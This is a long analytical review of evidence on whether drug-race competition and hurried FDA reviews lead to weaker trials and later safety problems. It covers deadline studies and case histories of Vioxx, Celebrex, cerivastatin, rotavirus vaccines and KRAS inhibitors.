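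Drugs for rare diseases also explain part of the trend. Of the 49 drugs in 2020, 30 were designated for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. The two pivotal trials of risdiplam, for spinal muscular atrophy, enrolled only 201 people in total, probably because the disease is so rare. In the Australian data, applications for rare cancers had 3.3 times the odds of relying on a single-arm or observational study, while coming second to market did not predict weak trial design.

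Trials may also have shrunk because drugs are better targeted, which probably justifies some of the small cancer trials but can't justify all of them. If doctors can identify the patients whose tumours have a particular mutation, a drug may work so well in them that a small trial is enough. But Tibau and colleagues rated 61% of the trials behind converted accelerated approvals as showing low clinical benefit, on a European scale that takes side effects and quality of life into account. Single-arm trials get limited credit on this scale, so some of those drugs may be better than their ratings. Drugs that required a genetic test were not confirmed significantly sooner than others.

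Patients have also asked for faster access, and the FDA created accelerated approval in response to patient advocates. People with a fatal disease may reasonably accept a risk that others would refuse. Patients exert influence mainly through the regulator, so it may not be possible to separate the effect of their demand from the effect of the regulator's flexibility.

The remaining explanation is competition, and Kao's results give a rough idea of its effect. Random assignment fell by about one and a half percentage points after a competitor's approval, but by 18 points overall between 1995–97 and 2020. Even if no company had faced an approved competitor in the 1990s and every company did in 2020, an effect of that size would account for less than a tenth of the fall. Companies still racing for approval may behave differently from one whose competitor has already been approved, so the true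 effect could be larger, but it would have to be many times larger for competition to be the main cause.

Competition may matter more for the number of patients and the length of follow-up, which affect how many harms a trial can detect. The cohort studies don't report either measure separately for drugs with close and distant rivals. A fair comparison would match drugs that had a rival in late trials with drugs that didn't. The matched drugs would treat the same disease and have similar numbers of eligible patients, the same accepted endpoint and similar time left on their patents. Researchers could then compare how many people each company planned to treat, and for how long.

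The FDA's one-trial default lets researchers make this comparison over time. If racing companies respond most to a lower minimum, as the stopping-rule model predicts, drugs with close rivals should move to one trial sooner and enrol fewer patients in total. If companies just do what the regulator asks, drugs with and without close rivals should change together. Companies register their planned enrolment on ClinicalTrials.gov when a trial begins, so researchers can look for a difference before any of the new trials finish.

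## Faster approval and later safety problems

Most research on whether weak testing lets more harm reach patients looks at how quickly the FDA reviewed a drug. A review begins after the company has finished its pivotal trials, so these studies measure how fast the regulator worked, not whether companies ran fewer tests. A drug can get a quick review even after long, careful trials. The studies are still relevant to racing because they test whether less time for checking leads to more harm.

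### Fees and deadlines

By the late 1980s the FDA typically took 2.6 years to review a new drug, and AIDS activists and other patient groups were pressing it to move faster. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay a fee with each application, which came to $573,500 in 2004. In exchange, the FDA agreed to act on 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for drugs with priority review ("priority drugs") and 12 months for the rest. After another law in 1997, the standard deadline fell in stages to ten months. The FDA can meet its deadline by approving the drug, rejecting the application, or telling the company what to fix.

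Grabowski and Wang report in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety* that the average review time fell from 24.2 months in 1992 to 14.2 months in 2002. They also report that other economists attributed about two-thirds of the decline to the law. The fees paid for more reviewers, so the law could have made reviews faster without making them worse.

An application that misses its deadline by a day counts against the target as much as one that misses it by a year. *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) argues that reviewers therefore have a strong reason to finish just before the deadline and much less reason to hurry once it has passed. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine that missing a single deadline mainly hurts the agency's reputation, because investors, analysts and patient groups criticise the agency.

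### Before and after the law

Two studies compare drugs approved before and after 1992. Frank and colleagues (2014), in *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings*, counted new boxed warnings and withdrawals. They found more among the later drugs but could not establish that the 1992 law was the cause. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues (2006), in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, counted only boxed warnings and found no significant difference.

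Two other studies use the reports of adverse reactions that doctors, patients and companies send to the FDA. They test whether drugs that the agency reviewed faster had more serious reactions reported. Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, found that they did, while Grabowski and Wang found no link.

| Study | Drugs | Harm counted | Follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and colleagues | Approved before and after the 1992 law | New boxed warnings and withdrawals | Up to 16 years | 26.7 per 100 drugs after the law, 21.2 before |
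| Begosh and colleagues | Submitted 1981–2006 | Boxed warnings | Varies by drug | No significant difference |
| Olson | 310 approved 1990–2001 | Reported serious reactions | 2 years | More reactions after faster reviews |
| Grabowski and Wang | 293 approved 1992–2002 | Reported serious reactions | Year of launch and next two | No significant link with review time |

In Olson's data, a review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more serious drug reactions, 11% more reactions that led to hospitalisation and 11% more that led to death. These figures come from *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, a federal agency that helped pay for the study.

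Grabowski and Wang used the same kind of reports as Olson and made similar adjustments. Their results may differ partly because Olson included drugs from 1990 and 1991. Drugs approved between 1990 and 1992 spent an average of 31 months in review, compared with under 17 months for those approved from 1996. Including more of the earlier drugs widens the range of review times, which makes an effect easier to detect, but other things besides review times were also different in that period.

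The two studies also measured the use of each drug differently. Grabowski and Wang used data on sales to pharmacies and hospitals, while Olson relied on a household survey, which can miss drugs for rare diseases. If the survey undercounted patients on drugs with fast reviews, those drugs would look more dangerous than they were.

Grabowski and Wang did find a link between faster review and reported deaths when they entered review time in months instead of on a logarithmic scale. A review one year shorter was associated with 1.2 more reported deaths per drug per year, compared with an average of 12. Grabowski and Wang suspect that a few unusual drugs were responsible. Neither study found a separate effect of the law after accounting for review time.

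### Use, reporting and follow-up

A drug that more people take will produce more reports, even if it is no more dangerous. If it seriously harms 1 patient in 10,000, it will harm about 10 people when 100,000 take it and about 50 when 500,000 do. Doctors are more likely to notice 50 cases than 10, so wide use can lead to a boxed warning. Begosh and colleagues found that drugs with more early prescriptions were more likely to get one. Some of the increase that Frank and colleagues found could therefore come from wider use of newer drugs.

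Reporting habits can also change the number of adverse reactions reported. Lasser, Allen and colleagues, in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, cite an estimate that less than 10% of adverse reactions are reported to the FDA's system. If that share rose from 8% to 10%, the number of reports would rise by a quarter with no change in the drugs.

In Canada, reported drug reactions rose from 4,663 in 1998 to 41,923 in 2011, while retail prescriptions only about doubled, according to *How safe are new drugs*. Reports per million prescriptions rose from about 18 to about 80. Yet the share of new drugs that eventually left the Canadian market did not change between the early 1990s and the late 2000s. Medicines are unlikely to have become four times as dangerous in 13 years, so most of the rise probably came from changes in reporting habits. These habits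 may also differ between drugs of the same age. Grabowski and Wang suggest that doctors may report more reactions to novel drugs out of scientific curiosity.

Studies with short follow-up can miss harm that takes years to discover. Only half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction, according to research cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*. Frank and colleagues could follow some drugs for 16 years, but the newest drugs in Begosh and colleagues' study had been on sale for less than a year. Olson's study and Grabowski and Wang's study counted only reactions from the first two or three years, so they provide little evidence about harms that take longer to appear.

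The FDA also introduced accelerated approval in 1992, and around the same time companies began launching far more drugs in the United States before anywhere else. *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag* (Olson, 2013) cites 44 such launches between 1982 and 1992 and 156 between 1993 and 2003. Before then, Americans were more likely to get a drug after Europeans had used it for some time and doctors already knew about some of its harms. Comparing the two periods therefore mixes the effect of faster reviews with the effect of losing that early warning.

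### Approvals just before a deadline

Comparing drugs approved under the same law avoids many of these problems. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, although they were no more likely to be first-in-class, according to Harvard Magazine.

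The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. Janet Woodcock, its head of drug evaluation, responded that the "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready", KFF Health News reported in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Douglas Throckmorton, another senior official, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter's revised data showed only 88 of 314 drugs approved that close to the deadline, so the two sides must have dated or classified many approvals differently.

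Carpenter admitted that he and his co-authors had left out four or five boxed warnings, but said the FDA's records also had errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports the corrected figures he published. Of the drugs approved just before a deadline, 15% later received a boxed warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5% of the others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. The corrected percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few disputed cases can change the ratio considerably.

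*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis with 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Approvals bunched before deadlines. A priority drug still under review in its sixth month was about eight times as likely to be approved that month as one in its fourth month, a pattern that did not exist before the law. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors that imply 95% confidence intervals of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

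Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from hurried work at the end of a review, when the FDA settles the label and may consult outside experts. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff raised concerns about a rush to finalise labels. A label sets the dose and lists who should avoid the drug, so a poor one can cause harm even if the FDA was right to approve the drug.

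But the FDA doesn't choose at random which drugs to approve near a deadline. It may quickly approve a drug that is clearly safe and spend longer on one that raises doubts. If this explained the whole result, drugs approved after the deadline should do worst, since they presumably raised the most doubts. The 2007 paper found instead that drugs approved just before a deadline had different outcomes after launch from both very early and late approvals. That makes this explanation less convincing, though reviewers may also have used the extra time to fix problems with the late drugs.

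FDA economists and scientists later re-examined the question. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, studied more than 200 drugs submitted from November 1997 and launched before 2010. Of these, 11 left the market for safety reasons and 30 received new boxed warnings. RAPS reported that how close an approval came to the deadline did not predict either outcome.

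In the same year, Nicholas Downing and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about deadlines. They followed 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 for a median of 11.7 years, and 32% had at least one new safety problem. These problems were significantly more common in drugs approved near a deadline, as well as in biologics, psychiatric drugs and drugs given accelerated approval (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*).

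Downing and colleagues counted 123 events, of which 59 were FDA safety communications, a milder warning that Schick and colleagues left out. Schick and colleagues had at most 41 affected drugs, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. The FDA also had a stake in the answer, and Schick's coauthor Clark Nardinelli had written to the *New England Journal of Medicine* for the agency in the 2008 dispute. Deadlines are more likely to have had a moderate effect than none, but the sevenfold estimate for withdrawals is too uncertain to rely on.

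Schick and colleagues also found that the number of patients in a drug's trials did not predict later harm. But regulators ask for more patients when a drug worries them, so the riskiest drugs may have the largest trials. A comparison across drugs could therefore miss a benefit from the extra patients.

### Holidays and month ends

Regulators also hurry at times that have no legal significance. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined approvals in the United States, Europe and Asia. December accounted for 15% of US approvals and 21% of those elsewhere, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also bunched in the last ten days of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving in the United States and before the Lunar New Year in Asia, but neither holiday had this effect outside its own region. Cohen and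 colleagues think officials were trying to finish pending work before these dates. An annual quota wouldn't explain the US peak in December, because the FDA counts its approvals by a budget year that ends in September.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. The excess for drugs approved at the end of a month was similar in the United States and about 8% in Europe. Drugs approved before Thanksgiving had more reported adverse effects in the United States but not in Europe. The December excess was larger in years when officials left more of their approvals until that month.

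Cohen and colleagues tested whether companies had timed weak applications to reach reviewers in December, and found no surge in US applications in the months that would lead to a December decision. Drugs due for a decision in December had no more reported harm than others, so the higher reported harm seems to be linked to actual approval in December. Drugs approved that month were no more novel in their chemistry or biological target, and the US results held after adjustment for how widely patients used each drug.

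Holidays are unrelated to a drug's patent or rivals, so this is some of the best evidence that hurried checking causes harm. But the 20% figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. With the full set of controls, the December result is statistically significant in Europe but narrowly misses the usual threshold in the United States. The analysis also counts a drug once for every disease it treats, so it includes fewer drugs than observations.

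Cohen and colleagues estimate that hurried reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and Europe. They count each additional reported death as caused by the drug, though the person reporting it may only have suspected a connection. Under-reporting would instead make the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

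### Faster trials with the FDA's advice

The Breakthrough Therapy Designation cut clinical development time by 23%, so it is more relevant than review speed to whether companies can test faster without causing harm. But the time savings came from the regulator's advice rather than pressure from rivals.

The designated drugs spent less time in trials and had more reported adverse events per patient than drugs without the designation. The difference in adverse events may partly reflect the type of drug, since more of the designated drugs were for cancer, and cancer drugs tend to have serious side effects. Chandra and colleagues therefore searched for earlier drugs that would probably have received the designation if it had existed.

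They started with 60 designated drugs and looked for the most similar drugs submitted before the programme began in July 2012. They matched drugs on the type of molecule, the kind of disease, the use of other FDA programmes for speeding up approval, any boxed warning at approval, and whether the maker was a publicly listed company. They also matched 167 drugs without the designation to similar earlier drugs. This second set shows how trials were changing anyway. In its simplest form, the estimated effect of the programme is

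(change among designated drugs and their matches) − (change among other drugs and their matches).

In a version of the analysis measured in plain days, the designation saved 356 days between the start of Phase III and an application for approval, a period that averaged 1,458 days. As Chandra and colleagues expected, it did not change how long the FDA took to review a finished application. Fast Track, an older programme, offered most of the same benefits but not the intensive advice. Development of Fast Track drugs did not speed up after 2012, which suggests that the advice made the difference. Less experienced companies saved the most time in Phase III.

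Chandra and colleagues found that companies saved time by running simpler trials, and found no sign that they did so by enrolling fewer patients. The programme made Phase III trials 16 percentage points less likely to assign treatments at random and 45 points less likely to hide from both doctors and patients who received which treatment. At least for random assignment, the FDA's flexibility changed trials far more than competition did, since the fall was about ten times as large as the one Kao found after a competitor's approval.

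Chandra and colleagues found no detectable rise in harm from designated drugs when they counted adverse event reports per patient, though the total number of reports rose. They could rule out a per-patient increase of more than about 20%. They counted reports only for the first two to six months after approval, so their data would not show a harm that takes a year to develop. They chose this window partly because doctors often begin using a drug for other diseases after that.

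An increase in a rare harm could also go unnoticed, because the reports cover everything from headaches to deaths and common complaints can dominate the total. If 1% of reports concerned liver failure and the programme tripled that number, total reports would rise by only 2%.

The comparison is also small, with only 23 different earlier drugs matched to the 60 designated ones. Chandra and colleagues estimated the number of patients from pharmacy claims, which may miss drugs that hospitals give by infusion. Their study is good evidence that companies can save about a year of trials without a large increase in common, early side effects, but it provides little evidence about harms that are rare or slow to appear.

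### National priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which is intended to shorten the review of a complete application to one or two months, compared with a target of six months under priority review. Special treatment was already common. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that more than half of approved products had used at least one special designation or faster pathway.

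By December 2026, no drug reviewed with a voucher could have been on sale for more than about 18 months. That is long enough to reveal a common side effect, but too short to judge the programme's safety, because half of new boxed warnings take more than seven years to appear. Few warnings so far would therefore not be reassuring. If there were many early reports of side effects, that could simply be because many people were taking the drugs.

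The vouchers may eventually provide a better test of hurried review than priority status has. The FDA can award them for reasons such as lower prices or manufacturing in the United States, which have little to do with how risky a drug is. Researchers could compare drugs that received vouchers for these reasons with similar ones that went through a normal review.

### First drugs and follow-on drugs

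Even a well-tested drug can be risky for its first users, because nobody has experience with it. Grabowski and Wang found that priority drugs had 57 more reports of serious reactions per year than otherwise similar standard drugs. The average drug in their data had 60. Biologics and drugs with accelerated approval also had more of these reports. A priority drug is not necessarily first-in-class, so these results are only indirect evidence about drugs that reach the market first.

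Some of the difference also comes from the kinds of drug that receive priority review. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a study of drugs for rare diseases, found that those with priority review had more serious safety problems after approval. When the researchers considered all the factors together, only long-term use and a boxed warning at approval independently predicted these problems.

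Earlier use in other countries seems to make a drug safer for later patients. In Grabowski and Wang's data, a drug that had been on sale abroad for 12 months before its US launch had about 20 fewer serious reaction reports a year than one launched first in the United States. In a 2013 study, Olson also found fewer reactions after longer foreign use, but drugs launched first in the United States had fewer serious reactions than drugs launched first abroad, other things being equal. Olson suggests that companies may choose to launch in the United States first when their evidence is strong. Both results could be true if foreign use makes drugs safer but the drugs launched first in the United States are safer to begin with.

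A follow-on drug gets a weaker form of this benefit. Doctors may already know the harms caused by the shared mechanism, but not those specific to the second drug's chemistry. When the two drugs arrive a few months apart, doctors have little time to learn from the first.

In Carpenter and colleagues' 2012 paper, however, drugs for diseases that already had more treatments were more likely to receive new boxed warnings. The estimate implies that doubling the number of earlier drugs raises the odds of a warning by about 37%, with no clear change in withdrawals. This is one of the few direct links between a crowded field and later harm, but it isn't good evidence of racing because it counts only drugs that were already approved, not rivals still in trials. The FDA also sometimes gives every drug in a class the same boxed warning, so a drug in a large class may receive a warning because of harm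 found in another drug.

Follow-on drugs also leave the market sooner once a safety problem appears. Pink Sheet's *Medical Advances Get More Chances When Safety Issues Arise* reports that the FDA gives them little benefit of the doubt but works hard to keep medical advances available for at least some patients. The difference makes sense if patients can switch from a follow-on drug to a similar treatment but have no good substitute for the first of its kind. It also makes withdrawals a biased measure of how carefully racing companies tested their drugs. If the second drug in a race is withdrawn and the first stays on sale with a warning, the second company may have tested just as carefully as the first.

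## Five drug races in detail

Counts of warnings and withdrawals can't explain why a company tested a drug the way it did. For a few drugs, lawsuits and congressional inquiries have forced companies to release emails and plans that give some of the reasons. For others, the public record consists mostly of trial results and regulators' decisions.

| Race | Product ahead | Product behind |
|---|---|---|
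| COX-2 painkillers | Celebrex, December 1998 | Vioxx, May 1999 |
| Statins | Lipitor, December 1996 | Baycol (cerivastatin), June 1997 |
| Rotavirus vaccines | RotaTeq, February 2006 | Rotarix, April 2008 |
| KRAS cancer drugs | Sotorasib, May 2021 | Adagrasib, December 2022 |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Pfizer–BioNTech, 11 December 2020 | Moderna, 18 December 2020 |

The dates are for US approval or, for the COVID-19 vaccines, emergency authorisation. Lipitor and Baycol followed several older statins, and RotaTeq followed a vaccine that had failed.

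### Vioxx and Celebrex

Older painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain, while blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. In the late 1990s several companies were developing drugs that would block only COX-2. Searle submitted its application for Celebrex in June 1998 (Witter 1998, *Medical Officer Review*). Merck was about six months behind with Vioxx, and three other companies had similar drugs on the way, according to The New York Times' *Painkiller To Get Quick FDA Review*. Some analysts thought Celebrex sales could reach $4 billion, when the world market for prescription painkillers was $5 billion.

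Aspirin protects against heart attacks by blocking COX-1 in platelets, the blood cells that form clots, but Vioxx does not block COX-1. Merck's scientists therefore predicted in 1996 that patients on Vioxx would have more heart disease than those on an aspirin-like drug. By April 1998 they also knew that Vioxx disabled one of the blood vessels' own defences against clots, as the epidemiologist Bruce Psaty told a Senate Finance Committee hearing in 2004.

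In emails from February 1997, Merck staff discussed whether to let patients in the Vioxx trials take aspirin, which would have hidden much of the drug's advantage for the stomach. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) quotes a Merck executive, Briggs Morrison, warning that patients without aspirin would have more clots, which would "kill [the] drug". His colleague Alise Reicin suggested excluding people with heart disease so that a difference between the groups "would not be evident".

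These emails are good evidence that Merck's commercial interests influenced its trial designs, but they don't mention Celebrex. According to California Healthline's *Internal E-mails Indicate Merck Was Aware of Vioxx Risks*, Merck wanted to "minimize the unflattering comparison" with older, cheaper painkillers, a worry it would have had even if Vioxx had been the only COX-2 drug.

By the time the FDA approved Vioxx, 752 patients had taken one of its usual doses for at least a year, while the international guideline expects 100. An FDA reviewer noticed that heart attacks, strokes and similar events were about three times as common on Vioxx as on a placebo in six-week studies, but wrote that only a larger database could settle the matter. A later trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With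 Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. If that excess built up evenly over the trial's planned three years, the 752 patients would have suffered about four extra events in a year, too few to stand out even though Merck had tested far more patients than the guideline expects.

Both companies then ran large trials to show that their drugs were easier on the stomach. In VIGOR, Merck gave 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either naproxen or twice the highest dose of Vioxx approved for long-term use. Merck meant the trial to secure a label without the usual stomach warning, according to its briefing document for the FDA's advisers (Merck 2001). Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach problems compared with naproxen, but patients taking it had about five times as many heart attacks. Psaty estimated that treating 1,000 such patients with Vioxx for a year would prevent 24 stomach events, about eight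 of them serious, and cause six heart attacks.

Merck's article on VIGOR made the heart attacks easy to overlook. It reported the risk of a heart attack on naproxen relative to Vioxx, 0.2, but the risk of stomach problems on Vioxx relative to naproxen. It suggested that naproxen had protected the heart, without trial evidence that it does so. It also left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group. The journal's editors calculated in 2005 that including them raised the relative risk of a heart attack on Vioxx from 4.25 to 5. Karha and Topol report a relative risk of 2.38 for serious cardiovascular events as a whole (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 4.00).

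The makers of Celebrex also reported results selectively. Their trial, CLASS, compared Celebrex with older painkillers, and the published article described fewer ulcers with Celebrex after six months. *Reporting bias in medical research* notes that the researchers already had the full 12-month results, which showed no advantage. *In Documents on Pain Drug, Signs of Doubt and Deception* (Thomas, 2012) reports that a research director at Pfizer, which marketed Celebrex with Searle, wrote "They swallowed our story, hook, line and sinker" after a medical conference featured the study.

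Pfizer also left a 1999 trial of Celebrex unpublished. The consumer group Public Citizen pointed out that nobody mentioned it when the FDA's advisers discussed CLASS in February 2001. In the group's analysis of the trial, patients on Celebrex were 3.6 times as likely to have a cardiovascular event as those on a placebo. Pfizer denied hiding the trial. California Healthline's *Pfizer Disputes Allegations About Withholding Results of Celebrex Trial* notes that the analysis combined types of event that the study had kept separate.

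Merck's marketing shows the rivalry most clearly. *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005) draws on more than 20,000 pages of company documents. In May 2000 Merck told its sales staff how to answer a competitor's claim that Vioxx caused more heart attacks than Celebrex. They were to show doctors a card suggesting that patients on Vioxx were eight times less likely to die of heart attacks and strokes than patients on older painkillers. The card used studies from before approval and omitted VIGOR. An FDA reviewer called such a comparison "scientifically inappropriate". The inquiry did not cover Pfizer's documents, so Pfizer's marketing may have been no better.

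There is less evidence that rivalry affected what Merck tested. In 2000 the company considered a trial to measure the heart risk directly and decided there was no "compelling marketing need" for one. Berman connects this decision to the competition with Celebrex, but the company's words that he quotes do not. Kao, citing a press report, says Merck withheld findings because it feared a comparison with Celebrex, but this claim concerns disclosure rather than testing. An investigation commissioned by Merck's board found in 2006 that senior managers had acted with integrity. In the Los Angeles Times article *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*, a securities lawyer questioned the report's objectivity because the company's own counsel had written it.

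Having a rival on the market also helped expose the harm. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, compared patients on Vioxx with similar patients on Celebrex and found that those taking Vioxx at the usual doses had a 50% higher risk of heart attack. The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial Merck ran to find a new use for Vioxx. Merck gave 2,600 people with a history of colon polyps either Vioxx or a placebo, and Vioxx doubled the risk of heart attack or stroke. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

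Graham estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. *Early Identification* gives a possible worldwide total of 1.3 million heart attacks, strokes and similar events. That figure appears to come from multiplying 80 million users by the excess risk in APPROVe, which assumes that everyone took the drug for about as long as the trial's patients did. Many people take painkillers for only a few weeks, so the true number is probably much lower.

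Merck knew VIGOR's safety results seven months after Vioxx's approval. Psaty told the senators that if the FDA had seen them before its decision, it might not have approved the drug without further studies. Waiting for the results would have put Vioxx about a year behind Celebrex instead of five months. This timing is the best reason to think the race mattered, though no released document shows Merck weighing the delay.

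Celebrex ran into similar trouble in December 2004, when Pfizer stopped a polyp trial because patients on the drug had more cardiovascular events (Nissen 2006, *ADAPT*). Celebrex stayed on the market with a boxed warning. PRECISION, a trial of about 24,000 patients published in 2016, found that moderate doses were no worse for the heart than naproxen or ibuprofen. Both companies had reported their trials selectively, but only one drug had to be withdrawn, partly because it was more dangerous.

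### Cerivastatin

Psaty cited the statins, which lower cholesterol, as drugs whose makers had started large, long trials early. Cerivastatin, which Bayer sold as Baycol, was an exception. When the FDA approved it in June 1997, five other statins were already on sale in the United States. Large trials had shown that simvastatin and pravastatin prevent heart attacks. Lipitor, introduced a few months earlier, lowered cholesterol more than any of the others. Bayer had shown only that Baycol lowered cholesterol, a surrogate endpoint, and at its first doses Baycol lowered it less than Lipitor did.

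Bayer responded with higher doses. The first tablets contained up to 0.3 mg, and the FDA approved 0.4 mg in 1999 and 0.8 mg in July 2000. At 0.8 mg, Baycol cut LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, by about 42%. Lipitor cut it almost as much at its lowest dose and by about 60% at its highest.

All statins occasionally cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can make the kidneys fail. Staffa, Chang and Green (2002), in *Cerivastatin and Reports of Fatal Rhabdomyolysis*, counted 3.16 reported deaths per million prescriptions of cerivastatin, compared with at most 0.19 for any other statin. Differences in reporting are unlikely to explain a sixteenfold gap. The risk was highest at high doses and in patients who also took gemfibrozil, another drug for blood fats. Bayer withdrew cerivastatin, which it sold as Baycol, from the US market in August 2001, after reports of 31 deaths there.

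*Incidence of Hospitalized Rhabdomyolysis in Patients Treated With Lipid-Lowering Drugs* (Graham et al., 2004) used health insurers' records to measure the risk more directly. Cerivastatin taken alone put about 5 patients in 10,000 in hospital with rhabdomyolysis each year, roughly 12 times the rate for three other statins. By the rule of three, a company would have to treat about 5,600 people for a year to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Among patients who also took gemfibrozil or a similar drug, the rate was about 1 in 10 a year, so treating 30 of them for a year would have given the same chance. Doctors already knew that gemfibrozil could cause muscle damage when combined with an older statin, so Bayer had good reason to run a small study of the combination, which would have cost far less than a large outcome trial.

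Some of Bayer's documents later became public through lawsuits. Psaty, Furberg and colleagues (2004) examined them in *Potential for Conflict of Interest in the Evaluation of Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions*. They found that within about 100 days of launching Baycol, Bayer had received reports suggesting a dangerous interaction with gemfibrozil. The company took more than 18 months to add a warning against using the two drugs together. Bayer disputed the paper's conclusions in a reply in the same journal.

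Baycol was too late to be the first statin, but to sell, it had to lower cholesterol nearly as much as its rivals. The sequence of doses is consistent with competition pushing Bayer into a more dangerous range, but Bayer would have had reason to raise the dose even without competitors, because its only statin was too weak at lower doses to help many patients. The slow warning has a simpler explanation, which is that warning doctors about a drug reduces its sales whether or not it has competitors.

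### Rotavirus vaccines

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. The first vaccine against it, Wyeth's RotaShield, won US approval in August 1998. In its trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants given a placebo developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. Chance could easily explain the difference, so the FDA approved it and listed the condition on the vaccine's label as a possible side effect.

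By July 1999 doctors had reported 15 cases of intussusception among infants given RotaShield, and US health officials suspended the vaccine's use. Wyeth withdrew it that October. *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine* (Murphy et al., 2001) estimated that it caused one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants. RotaShield's failure is poor evidence that racing degrades safety testing, because Wyeth was years ahead of its competitors and had tested the vaccine on several times as many people as a typical Phase III trial enrols.

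Merck and GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) were developing the next two vaccines. Merck enrolled 68,038 infants in its main trial of RotaTeq, and GSK enrolled 63,225 in its trial of Rotarix. About half of the infants in each received a placebo.

| Vaccine | Vaccinated infants with intussusception | Placebo infants with intussusception | Period after each dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotaTeq | 6 | 5 | 42 days |
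| Rotarix | 6 | 7 | 31 days |

With about 34,000 vaccinated infants, Merck had a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 11,000, slightly rarer than the harm from RotaShield. The trials were large enough to avoid repeating the earlier failure but could still miss a smaller risk. After launch, researchers found that both vaccines cause intussusception, in somewhere between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000 infants. Health authorities kept recommending them because they prevent far more serious illness than they cause.

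Neither company could save time by running a smaller trial, because regulators would not have accepted one after RotaShield. Doctors and parents were also wary, and a second failure might have ended demand for any rotavirus vaccine. Unlike most competing drug companies, each therefore had an interest in the other's product being safe. They still competed on where to launch. GSK won its first approval in Mexico in 2004, more than a year before publishing the full trial, while Merck reached the US market two years ahead of GSK.

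The larger trials also delayed new rotavirus vaccines. Parashar and colleagues estimated in 2003 that rotavirus was killing about 440,000 children a year, almost all of them in poorer countries. A vaccine that caused bowel obstruction in 1 infant in 5,000 could still have saved many lives there. More than six years passed between the withdrawal of RotaShield and the US approval of RotaTeq, although Merck would have needed some of that time even for a smaller trial.

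### Sotorasib and adagrasib

KRAS is a protein that drives many tumours when mutated, and for decades chemists could not find a drug that would bind to it. In 2013 researchers discovered a pocket in one mutant form, G12C, which occurs in about 13% of cases of the most common type of lung cancer. Amgen gave sotorasib to its first patient in August 2018, and Mirati followed with adagrasib in January 2019.

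Amgen received accelerated approval less than three years later, based on a single-arm trial in which tumours shrank in 36% of 124 patients. Mirati's approval came 18 months after Amgen's, based on responses in 43% of 112 patients.

Amgen had not established the best dose of sotorasib when it began selling the drug at 960 mg a day, which at first meant swallowing eight tablets. In the first trial, patients on 960 mg had little more of the drug in their blood than patients on 180 mg, and tumours shrank at lower doses too. The FDA therefore required Amgen to compare 960 mg with 240 mg after approval. *The Drug-Dosing Conundrum in Oncology* (Shah et al., 2021), written by FDA officials, uses sotorasib as an example and argues that companies should settle dosing questions earlier.

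In the comparison of 209 patients, tumours shrank in 33% of those on the high dose and 25% of those on the low one. Patients on the high dose had more severe side effects, and median survival was similar, at 13.0 months on the high dose and 11.7 on the low one. In December 2023 the FDA accepted that Amgen had met the requirement and left the dose at 960 mg. Amgen's original choice was defensible, but doctors had prescribed that dose for more than two years without knowing whether a quarter of it would work as well.

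Mirati's dose also caused side effects that led doctors to reduce it for about half of the 116 people treated in the company's main lung cancer trial.

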